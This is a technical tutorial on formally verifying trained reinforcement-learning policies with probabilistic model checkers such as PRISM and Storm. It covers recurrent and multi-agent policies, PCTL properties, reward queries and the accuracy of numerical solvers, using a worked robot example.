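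A version with a single number and no σ shows the difficulty. The robot's hidden state starts at 0 and updates to h = h_old/2 + s, where s is 0 at the start and 1 on the ledge. On successive visits to the ledge, h is 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, approaching 4/3. If the network goes back whenever h is below 1.2 and jumps otherwise, it behaves exactly like the policy with one bit. If the threshold is 2 instead, the robot always goes back, so it behaves like a memoryless policy. But the pair (s, h) is new on every visit, so in exact arithmetic the queue never empties.

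Computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so the hidden states eventually repeat, but this is little help when a layer of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^1024 possible states. In a larger environment the runs also branch, and each branch produces its own hidden states.

Marzari and Marchesini prove that a related problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The problem is to compute exactly, for a fixed observation, what share of the hidden states that can occur with it make the network choose a bad action. In their experiments, an exact method adapted from earlier work took about four minutes on a 4 × 4 grid and 18 minutes on an 8 × 8 grid, and did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid. The networks had only 4, 8 and 12 recurrent units.

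Their own method samples hidden states and uses a trained classifier to discard those that cannot occur. On the 8 × 8 grid, it estimates the share of bad hidden states at 13.4%, with a stated error of about one percentage point at 99% confidence. Without the classifier, the estimate is 21%. A hidden state that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as one that occurs in every run, so this share is not a failure probability. The guarantee also depends on how well the histories recorded in training cover the possible ones.

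### Following histories up to a limit

If every run ends after a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories, and the checker can give each its own state. The chain is then a tree, and the result holds for the actual recurrent network. But there can be too many histories to check. With two distinguishable outcomes per step, there are about a million histories of 20 steps and about a trillion of 40.

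The text generators that Spieker and colleagues checked are of this kind, since each state is the whole text so far. The size of their trees depended strongly on how certain the network was. For the manufacturing planner, the chain for one part had 934 states on average when the network was trained on 1% of the data and 16 when it was trained on 10%. Their tool can also refine a chain that leaves too much probability unexplored. It ranks the cut branches by the probability of reaching them times the probability cut off there, expands the highest-ranked ones and checks the chain again.

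The same idea works for recurrent policies in an environment. In the version of the robot that always goes back, only a tenth of the probability survives each round trip between start and ledge. After five round trips, we can send the remaining 0.00001 to a sink state. The fall probability then lies between 0.11111 and 0.11112, even though the full chain is infinite. The interval narrows much more slowly when runs seldom end early.

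### Extracting a finite-state controller

The other approach replaces the hidden state with a small set of memory nodes and checks the resulting controller. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, added a component to the network that compresses the hidden state into B values, each −1, 0 or 1, giving at most 3^B nodes. They then ran the modified network in simulation, recorded which nodes followed which, and model-checked the environment together with the controller. When the controller failed the requirement, the procedure either allowed more nodes or retrained the network on data derived from the failure, depending on how random the controller's choices were in critical states.

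Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, grouped similar hidden states by clustering instead. Their environments give each probability as an interval, and they computed the exact worst case over these intervals on pairs of environment state and controller node. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, their controllers, with at most nine nodes, had a median expected cost of 103.3, compared with about 116 for an earlier method that optimizes controllers directly. No policy can get below 94.2, the expected cost for an aircraft that sees the full state. They say that finding the best way to extract a controller from a recurrent network is an open problem.

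Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two extraction methods on larger models. Alergia, an algorithm from automata learning, records many runs of the network and merges histories after which the network behaved similarly. The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first, but limits its memory to a chosen number of nodes. The researchers estimated each recurrent network's value by simulation and computed each controller's value with a model checker. Higher values are better in every row, and each value is an average over the middle half of ten training runs.

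| Model | States | Network, simulated | Alergia controller (nodes) | SIG controller (3 nodes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, reward | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks, reward | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Large network, reward | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept, probability | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade, probability | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
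| Drone, probability | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Three nodes preserve most of the value on these tasks, and even the drone model grows to at most 1.56 million pairs. But the losses are not negligible. If the drone had to succeed with probability at least 0.6, the network would appear to pass in simulation, but both controllers would fail. The gap was wider in harder experiments, where a single policy had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one of these experiments, the gap grew as the network improved. An imitation network that was not restricted to a few nodes matched the original in that experiment, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the loss to the limited memory.

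The computed value therefore applies to the extracted controller and may differ from the network's. In the tiny recurrent network with threshold 1.2, suppose the extraction rounds h down to a whole number between steps. The 0.5 left after the first return to the start becomes 0, so h is 1 on every visit to the ledge and the controller never jumps. The checker correctly computes 0.111 for this controller, but the network's value is 0.114. Rounding down to multiples of one half would have preserved the network's behavior on the second visit and given the network's value.

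Deploying the extracted controller instead of the network removes the problem, and the controller is small enough to store as a table. An engineer who keeps the network needs a bound on how much the two can differ. If their action distributions differ by at most δ after every possible history, then by the coupling argument used for dropped actions, the error over t steps is at most tδ. But extraction methods measure agreement only on sampled histories, which may include few of the situations that lead to failure.

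### Partial observation without memory

Researchers often use recurrent networks because the policy cannot see the full state. The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP with an observation function O. Partial observability alone does not change the construction, because the state s still determines a memoryless policy's choice π(O(s)). The chain runs over the true states and, as Carr and colleagues note, is no longer partially observable.

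Finding a good policy under partial observation is much harder than checking one. In an example from Carr and colleagues, three states look the same, and the agent needs two memory nodes to alternate between "up" and "down" and reach its target with the required probability of 0.9. In general, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, and no algorithm can compute the best value for every POMDP. An analyst can still compute the best value on the underlying MDP, where the policy observes the full state. No policy with partial observation can beat that value, so it serves as a bound. Galesloot and colleagues obtained the 94.2 for the aircraft in this way.

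### Several trained policies

Games and traffic involve several agents, each with its own network. In a turn-based model, every state belongs to exactly one agent, so fixing all the policies again leaves one distribution per state and hence a Markov chain. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) added support for such models to COOL-MC. The PRISM model includes a variable called `turn`, which a wrapper around the networks uses to select the network to query. The rest of the tool treats the wrapper as a single policy.

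Gross tried the method on four games, including a simplified Pokémon battle between two agents and a coin-collecting game for three agents on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Setting | Question | Result | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pokémon, 5 hit points | agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Pokémon, 5 hit points | agent 2 wins | 0.66 | 222 | 14 s |
| Pokémon, 20 hit points | agent 1 uses its healing item | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
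| Pokémon, full battle | agent 1 wins | none | unknown | over 24 h |
| Coin collection | two agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Bandit game, 100 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

Checking the whole MDP for the battle with 20 hit points ran out of memory at about 31.5 million states. In the bandit game, where each agent repeatedly picks one of two options, the whole MDP could be stored for at most 23 agents. The time per state rises with the number of agents, so 100 states took almost five minutes.

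The wrapper always takes each network's most probable action, so the results do not cover agents that sample their actions. It does not support questions about rewards, because it does not record which agent receives which reward. An agent that is out of the game still takes its turn, with an action that only passes the turn on, so the expected number of steps would include these empty turns.

When agents move simultaneously, their choices form a joint action. If the agents draw their actions independently, the probability of the joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the chain follows from the formula for stochastic policies. A modeller who splits a simultaneous move into turns has to hide the first agent's choice from the second, or the second network will receive information it would not really have. The numbers of memory nodes also multiply, so two agents with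 three nodes each need up to nine copies of every model state.

When one agent has no fixed policy, for instance because it is a human player or another company's vehicle, its choices stay open. The model is then still an MDP, and the checker computes a minimum and a maximum. Suppose one network chooses the robot's route at the start and a second controller takes over on the ledge. If the network always picks "short" and the controller is unknown, the probability of a fall lies between 0.111 and 0.14. If the controller always goes back and the network is unknown, the probability lies between 0 and 0.111. A requirement of at most 0.12 is therefore guaranteed in the second case but not in the first.

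## Stating the property and reading the answer

Before a model checker can test a requirement such as "the robot should rarely fall", somebody has to write it as a formula, usually in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Most formulas for checking a policy fit on one line. The checker evaluates the formula exactly as written, so if it contains even a small mistake, the result is correct for that formula but not for the intended requirement.

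### State formulas and path formulas

A PCTL state formula is true or false in a single state, while a path formula is true or false for an entire path. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use PCTL to restrict what a learning agent may do and give this grammar, with Φ for state formulas and φ for path formulas:

Φ ::= true | label | Φ ∧ Φ | ¬Φ | P_J(φ)

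φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂

J is a range of probabilities, such as everything up to 0.12. To evaluate P_J(φ) in a state s, the checker computes the total probability of the paths from s that satisfy φ and tests whether it lies in J. The path operators have the following meanings:

- X Φ ("next"): Φ holds after one step.
- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until"): the path reaches a state where Φ₂ holds, and Φ₁ holds in every state before it.
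- Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂: the same, but the path gets there within n steps.

Two abbreviations cover most practical cases. F Φ ("eventually") stands for true U Φ, and G Φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬Φ.

In PRISM's notation, the requirement that the robot fall with probability at most 0.12 is `P<=0.12 [ F "fall" ]`. Storm's *Properties* describes Storm's input as an extended subset of PRISM's property language, so simple formulas work in both tools. PCTL only allows comparisons with a threshold, but both tools also accept `P=?`, which returns the probability. The number is usually more useful because it can be compared with any threshold.

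Here are some formulas for the robot that takes "short" and "back", evaluated at the start:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `P=? [ X s=1 ]` | on the ledge after one step | 0.2 |
| `P=? [ F "fall" ]` | ever falls | 1/9 |
| `P=? [ F<=4 "fall" ]` | falls within four steps | 0.11 |
| `P=? [ F "goal" ]` | ever reaches the goal | 8/9 |
| `P=? [ s!=1 U "goal" ]` | reaches the goal without touching the ledge | 0.8 |
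| `P=? [ G !"fall" ]` | never falls | 8/9 |
| `P<=0.12 [ F "fall" ]` | falls with probability at most 0.12 | true |
| `P<=0.25 [ F P>=0.5 [ F "fall" ] ]` | seldom enters a state from which a fall is likely | true |

The until formula gives 0.8 because the robot has to succeed on its first step. The difference from 8/9, about 0.089, is the probability of reaching the goal after at least one visit to the ledge.

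The last formula in the table is nested. The checker first evaluates the inner formula, which is true on the ledge and in the fall state. It then computes the probability of ever entering one of them, which is 0.2 here. The inner formula must use a threshold instead of `P=?` because the outer formula needs a true or false value for each state.

Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often derive thresholds from the failure rates of system components and from a broader argument about what is acceptable in the intended use.

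"Until" is the operator to use when a policy has to finish a task and obey a rule along the way. Gross required a taxi to complete two jobs and, until then, never to carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

```
P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]
```

He applied this to six networks that a language model had written only to complete the two jobs. All six complete them with probability 1. Four also satisfy the fuel rule, but the other two satisfy the combined requirement with probability 0, so they must break the fuel rule with probability 1. In general, a low value for an until formula can also mean that the policy fails to reach the target, so it helps to compute the "eventually" probability as well.

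PCTL formulas describe states, so a question about actions, such as whether the robot ever jumps, needs an extra variable in the model. The PRISM FAQ shows how to put this variable in a small separate module. The variable must not be an input to the network.

### Expected rewards and infinite answers

A reward query uses R in place of P. According to PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, the tool uses the word "reward" even for quantities that one would like to keep small, such as time or energy. The robot's "steps" structure gives 1 to every state that is not final, so the expected number of steps until the run ends is

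```
R{"steps"}=? [ F s>=3 ]
```

Let e₀ and e₁ be the expected numbers of remaining steps from the start and from the ledge. Then

e₀ = 1 + 0.2 e₁

e₁ = 1 + 0.5 e₀

and so e₀ = 1.2 / 0.9 = 4/3.

Someone who wants to know how quickly the robot reaches its goal might write `R{"steps"}=? [ F "goal" ]` instead. The answer is infinity, although 80% of runs reach the goal in a single step. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* states the convention that the expected reward until a target is infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is less than 1. PRISM's developers chose this convention because a path that never reaches its target will usually keep collecting reward forever. The robot takes no more steps after a fall, so that reason does not apply to it, but the convention still does. The infinite answer therefore shows only that some runs miss the goal, not how long successful runs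 take.

One remedy is to make every final state a target, as in the query that gave 4/3. Volk and colleagues do this for the children's game Orchard, computing the expected number of rounds until either the players or the raven wins. The expected value should always be reported with the probability of success, because a policy can end its runs quickly by failing, as the robot that jumps from the ledge does.

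Another remedy is to average over the successful runs only. For this, one can build a new chain in which every run succeeds. If v(s) is the probability of reaching the goal from s, the new chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) v(s′) / v(s)

and leaves out states with v(s) = 0. For the robot, v is 8/9 at the start, 4/9 on the ledge and 1 at the goal. The new chain goes from the start to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the ledge with probability 0.1, and from the ledge it always returns to the start. The expected number of steps is now 11/9, or about 1.22. The runs that end in a fall take 20/9 steps on average, and weighting the two averages by 8/9 and 1/9 gives 4/3 again.

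A probability with a step limit may be the most practical alternative. The query `P=? [ F<=4 "goal" ]` gives 0.88, so the robot reaches its goal within four steps in 88% of runs.

Storm also has a query for conditional probabilities. `P=? [ F "fall" || F s=1 ]` gives the probability of a fall among the runs that visit the ledge, which is (1/9) / 0.2 = 5/9. In Orchard, the players win with probability 0.63 under the best policy, but Volk and colleagues compute a maximum winning probability of 0.32 given that the raven gets within one step of the orchard. Programmers may misread the double bar as "or", its meaning in many programming languages, but Storm uses a single bar for "or". For the robot, `P=? [ F "goal" || F "fall" ]` gives 0 because no run that falls also reaches the goal, whereas the probability of reaching one or the other is 1.

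When PRISM computes the expected reward until a run reaches a target, it does not count the target's own state reward. In the short model from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, only the survival state, which loops back to itself, has a reward, so the expected reward until survival or death would be 0 for every policy. The total reward, which PRISM writes as `R=? [ C ]`, would be infinite for any policy with a positive chance of survival. Querying the probability of survival directly avoids both problems.

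### Why a checked reward can differ from the training return

Most reinforcement learning maximizes a discounted return, in which a reward after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An ordinary reward query does not discount rewards, so its result can differ from the discounted return even when training and checking use the same transition probabilities and rewards.

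They can also rank policies differently. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that takes it to the goal and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, its expected reward equals its probability of reaching the goal.

| Policy | Without discounting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short, back | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| short, jump | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| long | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.783 |

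The detour takes at least two steps, so discounting reduces its reward the most. If γ is between about 0.71 and 0.88, "short" with "back" is the best policy for the training objective, although another policy never falls. Below 0.71, "short" with "jump" earns more. If the model checker then gives a poor result, the network may already have learned the policy that maximizes the training objective, in which case longer training would not help.

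To reproduce the training figure, one can add the discount factor to the query. PRISM had no discounted properties when its developer answered a user's question in Parker (2010), in *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*. Storm (2025) added them for Markov chains and MDPs in version 1.11.0, and PRISM followed with version 4.11 in October 2026. In PRISM, the query for the second column of numbers is

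```
R{"win"}=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]
```

where the reward structure "win" gives each action its chance of reaching the goal in one step: 0.8 for "short", 0.3 for "jump" and 0.9 for "go". In an older version, one can multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining 1 − γ to an extra final state without rewards. The run then collects a reward at step t only if it has survived t steps, which happens with probability γᵗ, so an ordinary total-reward query gives the discounted value.

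PRISM also requires rewards to be non-negative in all these accumulated-reward queries. If training gives +1 for the goal and −1 for a fall, the user can put gains and losses into separate reward structures and subtract the expected losses from the expected gains. The robot's expected undiscounted reward is 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9.

If the figures still disagree, the cause may be exploration, a time limit on training episodes, or penalties that exist only in the training program.

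### Comparing the policy with the best and worst possible values

Is a fall probability of 1/9 good or bad? When the whole MDP fits into memory, two more queries put the number into context:

```
Pmin=? [ F "fall" ]
Pmax=? [ F "fall" ]
```

The first returns 0 and the second 0.14, so some policy never falls and even the worst falls in only 14% of runs. The environment is therefore fairly safe, but the trained policy still falls almost 80% as often as the worst one. It also falls more often than a robot that picks its actions uniformly at random, which falls with probability about 0.062.

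Storm rejects `P=?` on an MDP and requires one of these two forms. It accepts formulas with a threshold, but such a formula is true only if it holds under every policy. On the robot's MDP, `P<=0.1 [ F "fall" ]` is false because the robot falls with probability 0.14 under one policy, and `P>0.1 [ F "fall" ]` is also false because the robot never falls under another. In a state of a Markov chain, exactly one of the two formulas is true. If both are false when the policy is supposed to be fixed, the user has probably checked the whole MDP by mistake.

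Gross and Spieker stress that the values for the whole MDP are bounds and do not measure how well the trained policy performs. They also write that a value of 1 for reaching the goal indicates that a path to the goal exists. This understates the result, because a path exists whenever the maximum probability is above 0, and a maximum of 1 means that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

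The policy's own value must lie between the minimum and the maximum, apart from small numerical errors. If it doesn't, the set-up contains a mistake, such as two different values for the slip probability. For example, the robot's network chooses "short" on the ledge, where that action is unavailable. If the checking program makes the robot stay there forever, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.8. Every policy on the MDP reaches it with probability at least 0.86, so the chain must contain behaviour that the MDP does not allow.

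The same faulty chain has a fall probability of 0, which lies within the range of 0 to 0.14 and so does not reveal the fault. It is therefore better to compare several properties with their ranges. Even if all the values lie within their ranges, the set-up may still be wrong. For example, a network that receives a wrongly scaled input is still a policy for the MDP, so its values always lie within the ranges.

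Expected rewards have best and worst values too. According to PRISM's FAQ, the minimum expected reward until a target is finite exactly when some policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the maximum is finite exactly when every policy does. The robot's minimum expected number of steps to the goal is therefore finite (2.11, by taking the detour), and the maximum is infinite.

A policy that is poor by one measure may still be a sensible compromise. If the run may end in either final state, the expected number of steps ranges from 1.2 to 2.11, and the fastest policy is also the one that falls most often. Among policies that fall with probability at most 1/9, the lowest expected number of steps is 4/3, achieved by choosing "short" and "back". The designer has to decide whether the extra speed is worth the extra falls. Storm and PRISM support such trade-offs with a `multi` query, which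 optimizes one quantity under limits on others. Volk and colleagues, for example, use it to find the longest expected game of Orchard among policies that win at least 60% of the time.

The comparison is less direct for properties with a step limit, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain. For instance, a risky action may be best just before time runs out. A network that does not receive the number of remaining steps as input may be unable to reach the best value, however well it is trained.

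When the whole MDP is too large to check, a simple hand-written policy can serve as a reference, because the chain it induces may still be small enough. Beating this reference shows that training achieved something, but not how much the trained policy could still improve.

### Errors in the property

Some errors come from details of the notation. The examples below again use the robot with "short" and "back" and PRISM's rules.

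| Written | Result | Intended | Result | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `P=? [ F<4 "fall" ]` | 0.1 | `P=? [ F<=4 "fall" ]` | 0.11 | strict limit excludes the fourth step |
| `P=? [ F s=1 & "goal" ]` | 0 | `P=? [ (F s=1) & (F "goal") ]` | 0.089 | "and" binds before F, so both must hold in the same state |
| `s=1 => P<=0.5 [ F "fall" ]` | true | `filter(forall, P<=0.5 [ F "fall" ], s=1)` | false | PRISM evaluates the formula at the start, where s=1 is false |
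| `P=? [ F "goal" ] / P=? [ F s=1 ]` | 4.44 | `P=? [ (F "goal") & (F s=1) ] / P=? [ F s=1 ]` | 0.444 | most successful runs never visit the ledge |

The third formula was correct in older versions of PRISM, which checked such properties in all states by default. Current versions can therefore return "true" when they run an old property file, even if the policy violates the requirement.

Reward queries allow a similar mistake. If the user leaves out the reward structure's name in braces, PRISM uses the first one in the file, so a query meant to return fuel consumption may return the number of steps.

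Other errors leave the notation correct but describe the wrong event. A label that never holds is especially dangerous in a safety check, because it makes every policy appear safe. If the modeller writes `label "fall" = s=5;` by mistake, no state has the label and the computed probability of a fall is 0. Storm prints the number of states with each label, and a count of zero is a reason to check the definition. The definition may still be correct, because a robot that always takes the detour never reaches the fall state, so its chain contains no state with that label. Checking a policy that is known to fail sometimes, such as "short" with "jump", distinguishes the two cases. If its probability of a fall is also 0, the label is wrong.

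An "eventually" property covers nothing after its target. A taxi may complete two jobs with probability 1 and still fail at its third. The property has to include any later behaviour that matters. For example, the formula

```
P>=0.99 [ F ("goal" & P>=0.99 [ G !"fall" ]) ]
```

requires the robot to reach a goal from which it will probably never fall. The model must then describe what happens after the goal, and the construction of the chain must not stop there. An "eventually" property also places no condition on the way to the target, which is why Gross needed "until" for the fuel rule.

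In a task that never ends, the probability of ever failing is often 1, however rare failures are, because small chances accumulate. A step limit gives a more useful figure, but it counts transitions of the model, which may not be the units the user has in mind. Each round of Orchard has two transitions, one for the throw of the die and one for the move, so a limit of 20 steps covers only 10 rounds. Volk and colleagues avoid this by giving each throw a reward of 1 and limiting the accumulated reward, with a query of the form `F{"rounds"}<=20`. The same form can limit fuel or money instead of time.

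### Several initial states

Both tools normally report the value at the initial state. For the robot, the probability of falling from that state is 1/9, which meets a limit of 0.12, but if the robot starts on the ledge, the probability is 5/9.

The checker usually computes the values for all states anyway, and PRISM's filters make them available. These queries return the value on the ledge, the highest value among the start and the ledge, and a list of all values:

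```
filter(state, P=? [ F "fall" ], s=1)
filter(max,   P=? [ F "fall" ], s<2)
filter(printall, P=? [ F "fall" ])
```

A filter covers only the states in the chain. If the chain was built from the start state alone, a maximum over `s<3` leaves out the detour without a warning, so the user has to build the chain from every intended starting state before applying the filter.

PRISM also accepts models with several initial states. According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*, `P=?` then returns the range of values over these states, and a formula with a threshold is true only if it is true in all of them. If the robot may begin in any state that is not final, the probability of a fall ranges from 0 to 5/9, so the requirement of at most 0.12 fails. In Storm's Python interface, the user has to read the value for each initial state separately. The helper function that Volk and colleagues give returns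 only the value for the first. That is enough for Orchard, which always starts the same way, but here it would miss the risk from the ledge.

If the probabilities of the starting states are known, an extra initial state can select a starting state at random according to those probabilities. If an operator puts the robot at the start 90% of the time and on the ledge 10% of the time, the overall probability of a fall is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.156. The extra state adds a step to every run, so "within four steps" becomes `F<=5`. This average suits a requirement on the whole operation, while a requirement that must hold wherever the robot begins calls for the maximum.

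## Computing the probabilities and how exact they are

A model checker computes reachability probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state whose probability can't be determined from the graph alone. It can solve a small system exactly. For a large one, it usually improves an approximation iteratively, and the common stopping test can end the iteration while the result is still far from the true probability.

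### States with probability 0 or 1

Suppose we want the probability of ever reaching a set T of target states. The checker begins with two searches on the graph of the chain:

1. Follow transitions backwards from T. A state that this search does not find has no path to the target, so its probability is 0.
2. Follow transitions backwards from the states with probability 0, without passing through T. A state that this search does not find can never lose its chance of reaching the target, so its probability is 1.

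For the robot that takes "short" and "back", T contains only the fall state. The first search finds the ledge and the start but not the goal, so the goal gets the value 0. The second search goes back from the goal and finds the start and the ledge but not the fall state, so the fall state gets the value 1. Only the values of the start and the ledge are left to compute.

For an until property, the first search passes only through states that satisfy the formula on the left of the "until".

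Both searches depend only on which transitions exist, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 they produce contain no rounding error. A graph search is enough to establish Gross's reported result that a network completes two taxi jobs with probability 1.

The searches also remove false solutions. For the robot whose network keeps choosing "short" on the ledge while the software ignores the command, the equation for the ledge is x₁ = x₁, which any number satisfies. This robot never falls, so the right value is 0, and the first search finds it. In general, the probabilities are the least solution of the equations, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states for the maximum over all policies.

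### The equations for the other states

Let the matrix A hold the probabilities of moving between the remaining states, and let b hold each state's probability of moving directly to a state with value 1. The unknown probabilities x satisfy

x = Ax + b

Every remaining state has a path out of the group, so the entries of Aⁿ shrink to 0 as n grows, and the solution is unique. For the robot, the equations are

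x₀ = 0.2 x₁

x₁ = 0.5 x₀ + 0.5

Substituting the second into the first gives x₀ = 0.1 x₀ + 0.1, so x₀ = 1/9 and x₁ = 5/9.

A property with a step limit needs no equation solver. Let p(s, k) be the probability of reaching T from s within k steps. It is 1 for states in T. For all other states, p(s, 0) = 0 and

p(s, k+1) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′, k)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The checker applies this rule as many times as the limit requires:

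| Steps allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall from the start | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Fall from the ledge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Expected rewards have similar equations. With r(s) for the reward in state s,

e(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) e(s′)

and e is 0 in the target states. A graph search first finds the states that may miss the target, whose expected reward is infinite by PRISM's convention. If every final state is a target, the robot's step count has the same matrix A as its fall probability, with 1 in place of each entry of b.

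### Elimination and iteration

Elimination removes one state at a time and redirects the transitions that pass through it. When we remove the ledge from the robot's chain, the 0.2 probability of moving there splits into 0.1 back to the start and 0.1 to the fall. The start now has a self-loop of 0.1, so we divide the 0.1 that leads to the fall by 1 − 0.1 and get a fall probability of 1/9.

Removing a state can connect each of its predecessors to each of its successors, so a chain that starts with few transitions may end up with many. In the worst case, the matrix for 100,000 states has 10 billion entries, which take 80 GB at eight bytes each. Chains without cycles avoid this problem because the checker can compute each state's probability after those of its successors, in a single pass. Trees of texts or histories have no cycles, and neither do models whose state includes a step counter. Storm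 has a separate solver for acyclic chains.

Large chains with cycles usually call for an iterative method. It starts with 0 for every remaining state and repeats one of these updates:

- **Value iteration** replaces x by Ax + b, using only values from the previous round. For Markov chains, PRISM lists this as the power method.
- **Jacobi** first solves each state's equation for its own value. The new value of s is (bₛ + Σ Aₛₜ xₜ) / (1 − Aₛₛ), with the sum over the states t other than s.
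- **Gauss–Seidel** uses the same formula but works with each new value as soon as it is available.

Each of these methods makes one pass over the transitions per round and stores a few numbers per state in addition to the chain. On the robot, value iteration gains about one correct digit every two rounds, and Gauss–Seidel gains about one per round.

Value iteration does the same calculation as the step-limit rule. After k rounds it has computed the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and it returns this as the probability of ever reaching the target.

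### Why small changes prove nothing

Programs that use value iteration usually stop when two successive rounds give nearly the same values. Consider a state that succeeds with probability 1 in 10 million at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays put. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of eventual success is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to 0.0000001. This change is below an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, so a program with that threshold stops and reports 0.0000001.

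A relative threshold compares the change with the value. If q is one in 10 million and ρ is the share of the original error that remains, the value is 0.5(1 − ρ) and the next change is about qρ. The relative change drops below 10⁻⁶ when ρ falls to 5/6. The program then stops at about 0.083, after about 912,000 rounds.

The change between rounds can be small because progress is slow. If each round multiplies the error by a factor c, the remaining error is c/(1 − c) times the last change. Here 1 − c is 0.0000002, so the error is about five million times as large as the change. A policy produces such a chain when it runs for a long time between rare events, for example when it is very unlikely to either finish the task or fail at any one step.

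Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel solve this case in one round because they divide by 1 − Aₛₛ, which gives 0.5. But they fail if we split the state into two. Each new state has the same small chances of success and failure and otherwise moves to the other, so there are no self-loops to divide out.

| Method | One state, absolute | One state, relative | Two states, absolute | Two states, relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
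| Value iteration | 0.0000001 | 0.083 | 0.0000001 | 0.083 |
| Jacobi | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 0.083 |
| Gauss–Seidel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 0.143 |
| Elimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two-state columns give the value of the state that the program updates first.

PRISM's *Solution methods and options* gives a default relative threshold of 10⁻⁶ and a limit of 10,000 rounds, after which PRISM stops with an error. With the power method, the slow example would reach this limit, and an error is better than returning 0.083. But a user who then raises the limit to a million rounds will get the wrong number.

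The source file *MinMaxEquationSolverSettings.cpp* in Storm 1.11.1.1 sets the defaults for MDPs. The precision is also 10⁻⁶, relative unless the user asks for absolute, and the method is "topological". This method splits the model into groups of states that can reach each other and solves the groups in order, starting from the end. It can solve a single-state group by division, but the two alternating states form one group, so the result depends on the solver it uses inside that group.

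These settings apply to a chain stored as an MDP with one action per state. If the chain is stored as a Markov chain, Storm uses its linear equation solvers, which have their own settings. Naming the method and keeping the log makes it clear which solver produced a result.

One can also lower the threshold, as Storm's *Troubleshooting* suggests for numerical problems. In the slow example, a relative threshold of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ brings value iteration within 0.1% of the true value. But the required threshold depends on the chain, and an analyst who doesn't know the true value can't tell whether the threshold is low enough.

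### Bounding the answer from both sides

*Interval iteration* adds a second set of values that starts too high. Lower values start at 0 and upper values at 1, and the same update applies to both. The true probability always lies between them. For the robot's fall from the start, this gives:

| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
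| 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.111 | 0.112 |

Checking whether a probability meets a threshold may take only a few rounds. Three rounds are enough to prove that the robot meets a requirement of at most 0.12, and four are enough to prove that it violates a requirement of at most 0.1.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a version that stops when the gap is below 2ε in every state, so the midpoint is within ε of the true value. The version in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) checks only the relative gap in the initial state and guarantees a relative error of at most ε there.

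The upper values need the graph search because, without it, an upper value of 1 on the ledge where the robot stays forever would remain 1 in every round. The search removes all such states from a Markov chain. In an MDP, however, a policy may be able to circle forever within a group of states, so the checker must merge each such group into a single state before it computes a maximum probability.

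Interval iteration takes about twice as much computation per round and doesn't speed up convergence on a slow chain. In the example with one slow state, the gap between the bounds shrinks by only 0.00002% per round and takes about 66 million rounds to fall below 2 × 10⁻⁶. PRISM supports the method for both Markov chains and MDPs with the switch `-intervaliter`.

*Sound value iteration* computes, for each state s, the probability p of reaching the target within k steps and the probability y of still being undecided after k steps. If the true values of all undecided states lie between l and u, the true value of s lies between p + yl and p + yu. The smallest and largest values of p / (1 − y) over all states can serve as l and u. To see this for the upper bound, let u be the largest true value among the undecided states. The state with that value satisfies u ≤ p + yu, so u ≤ p / (1 − y), which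 is at most the largest such ratio over all states.

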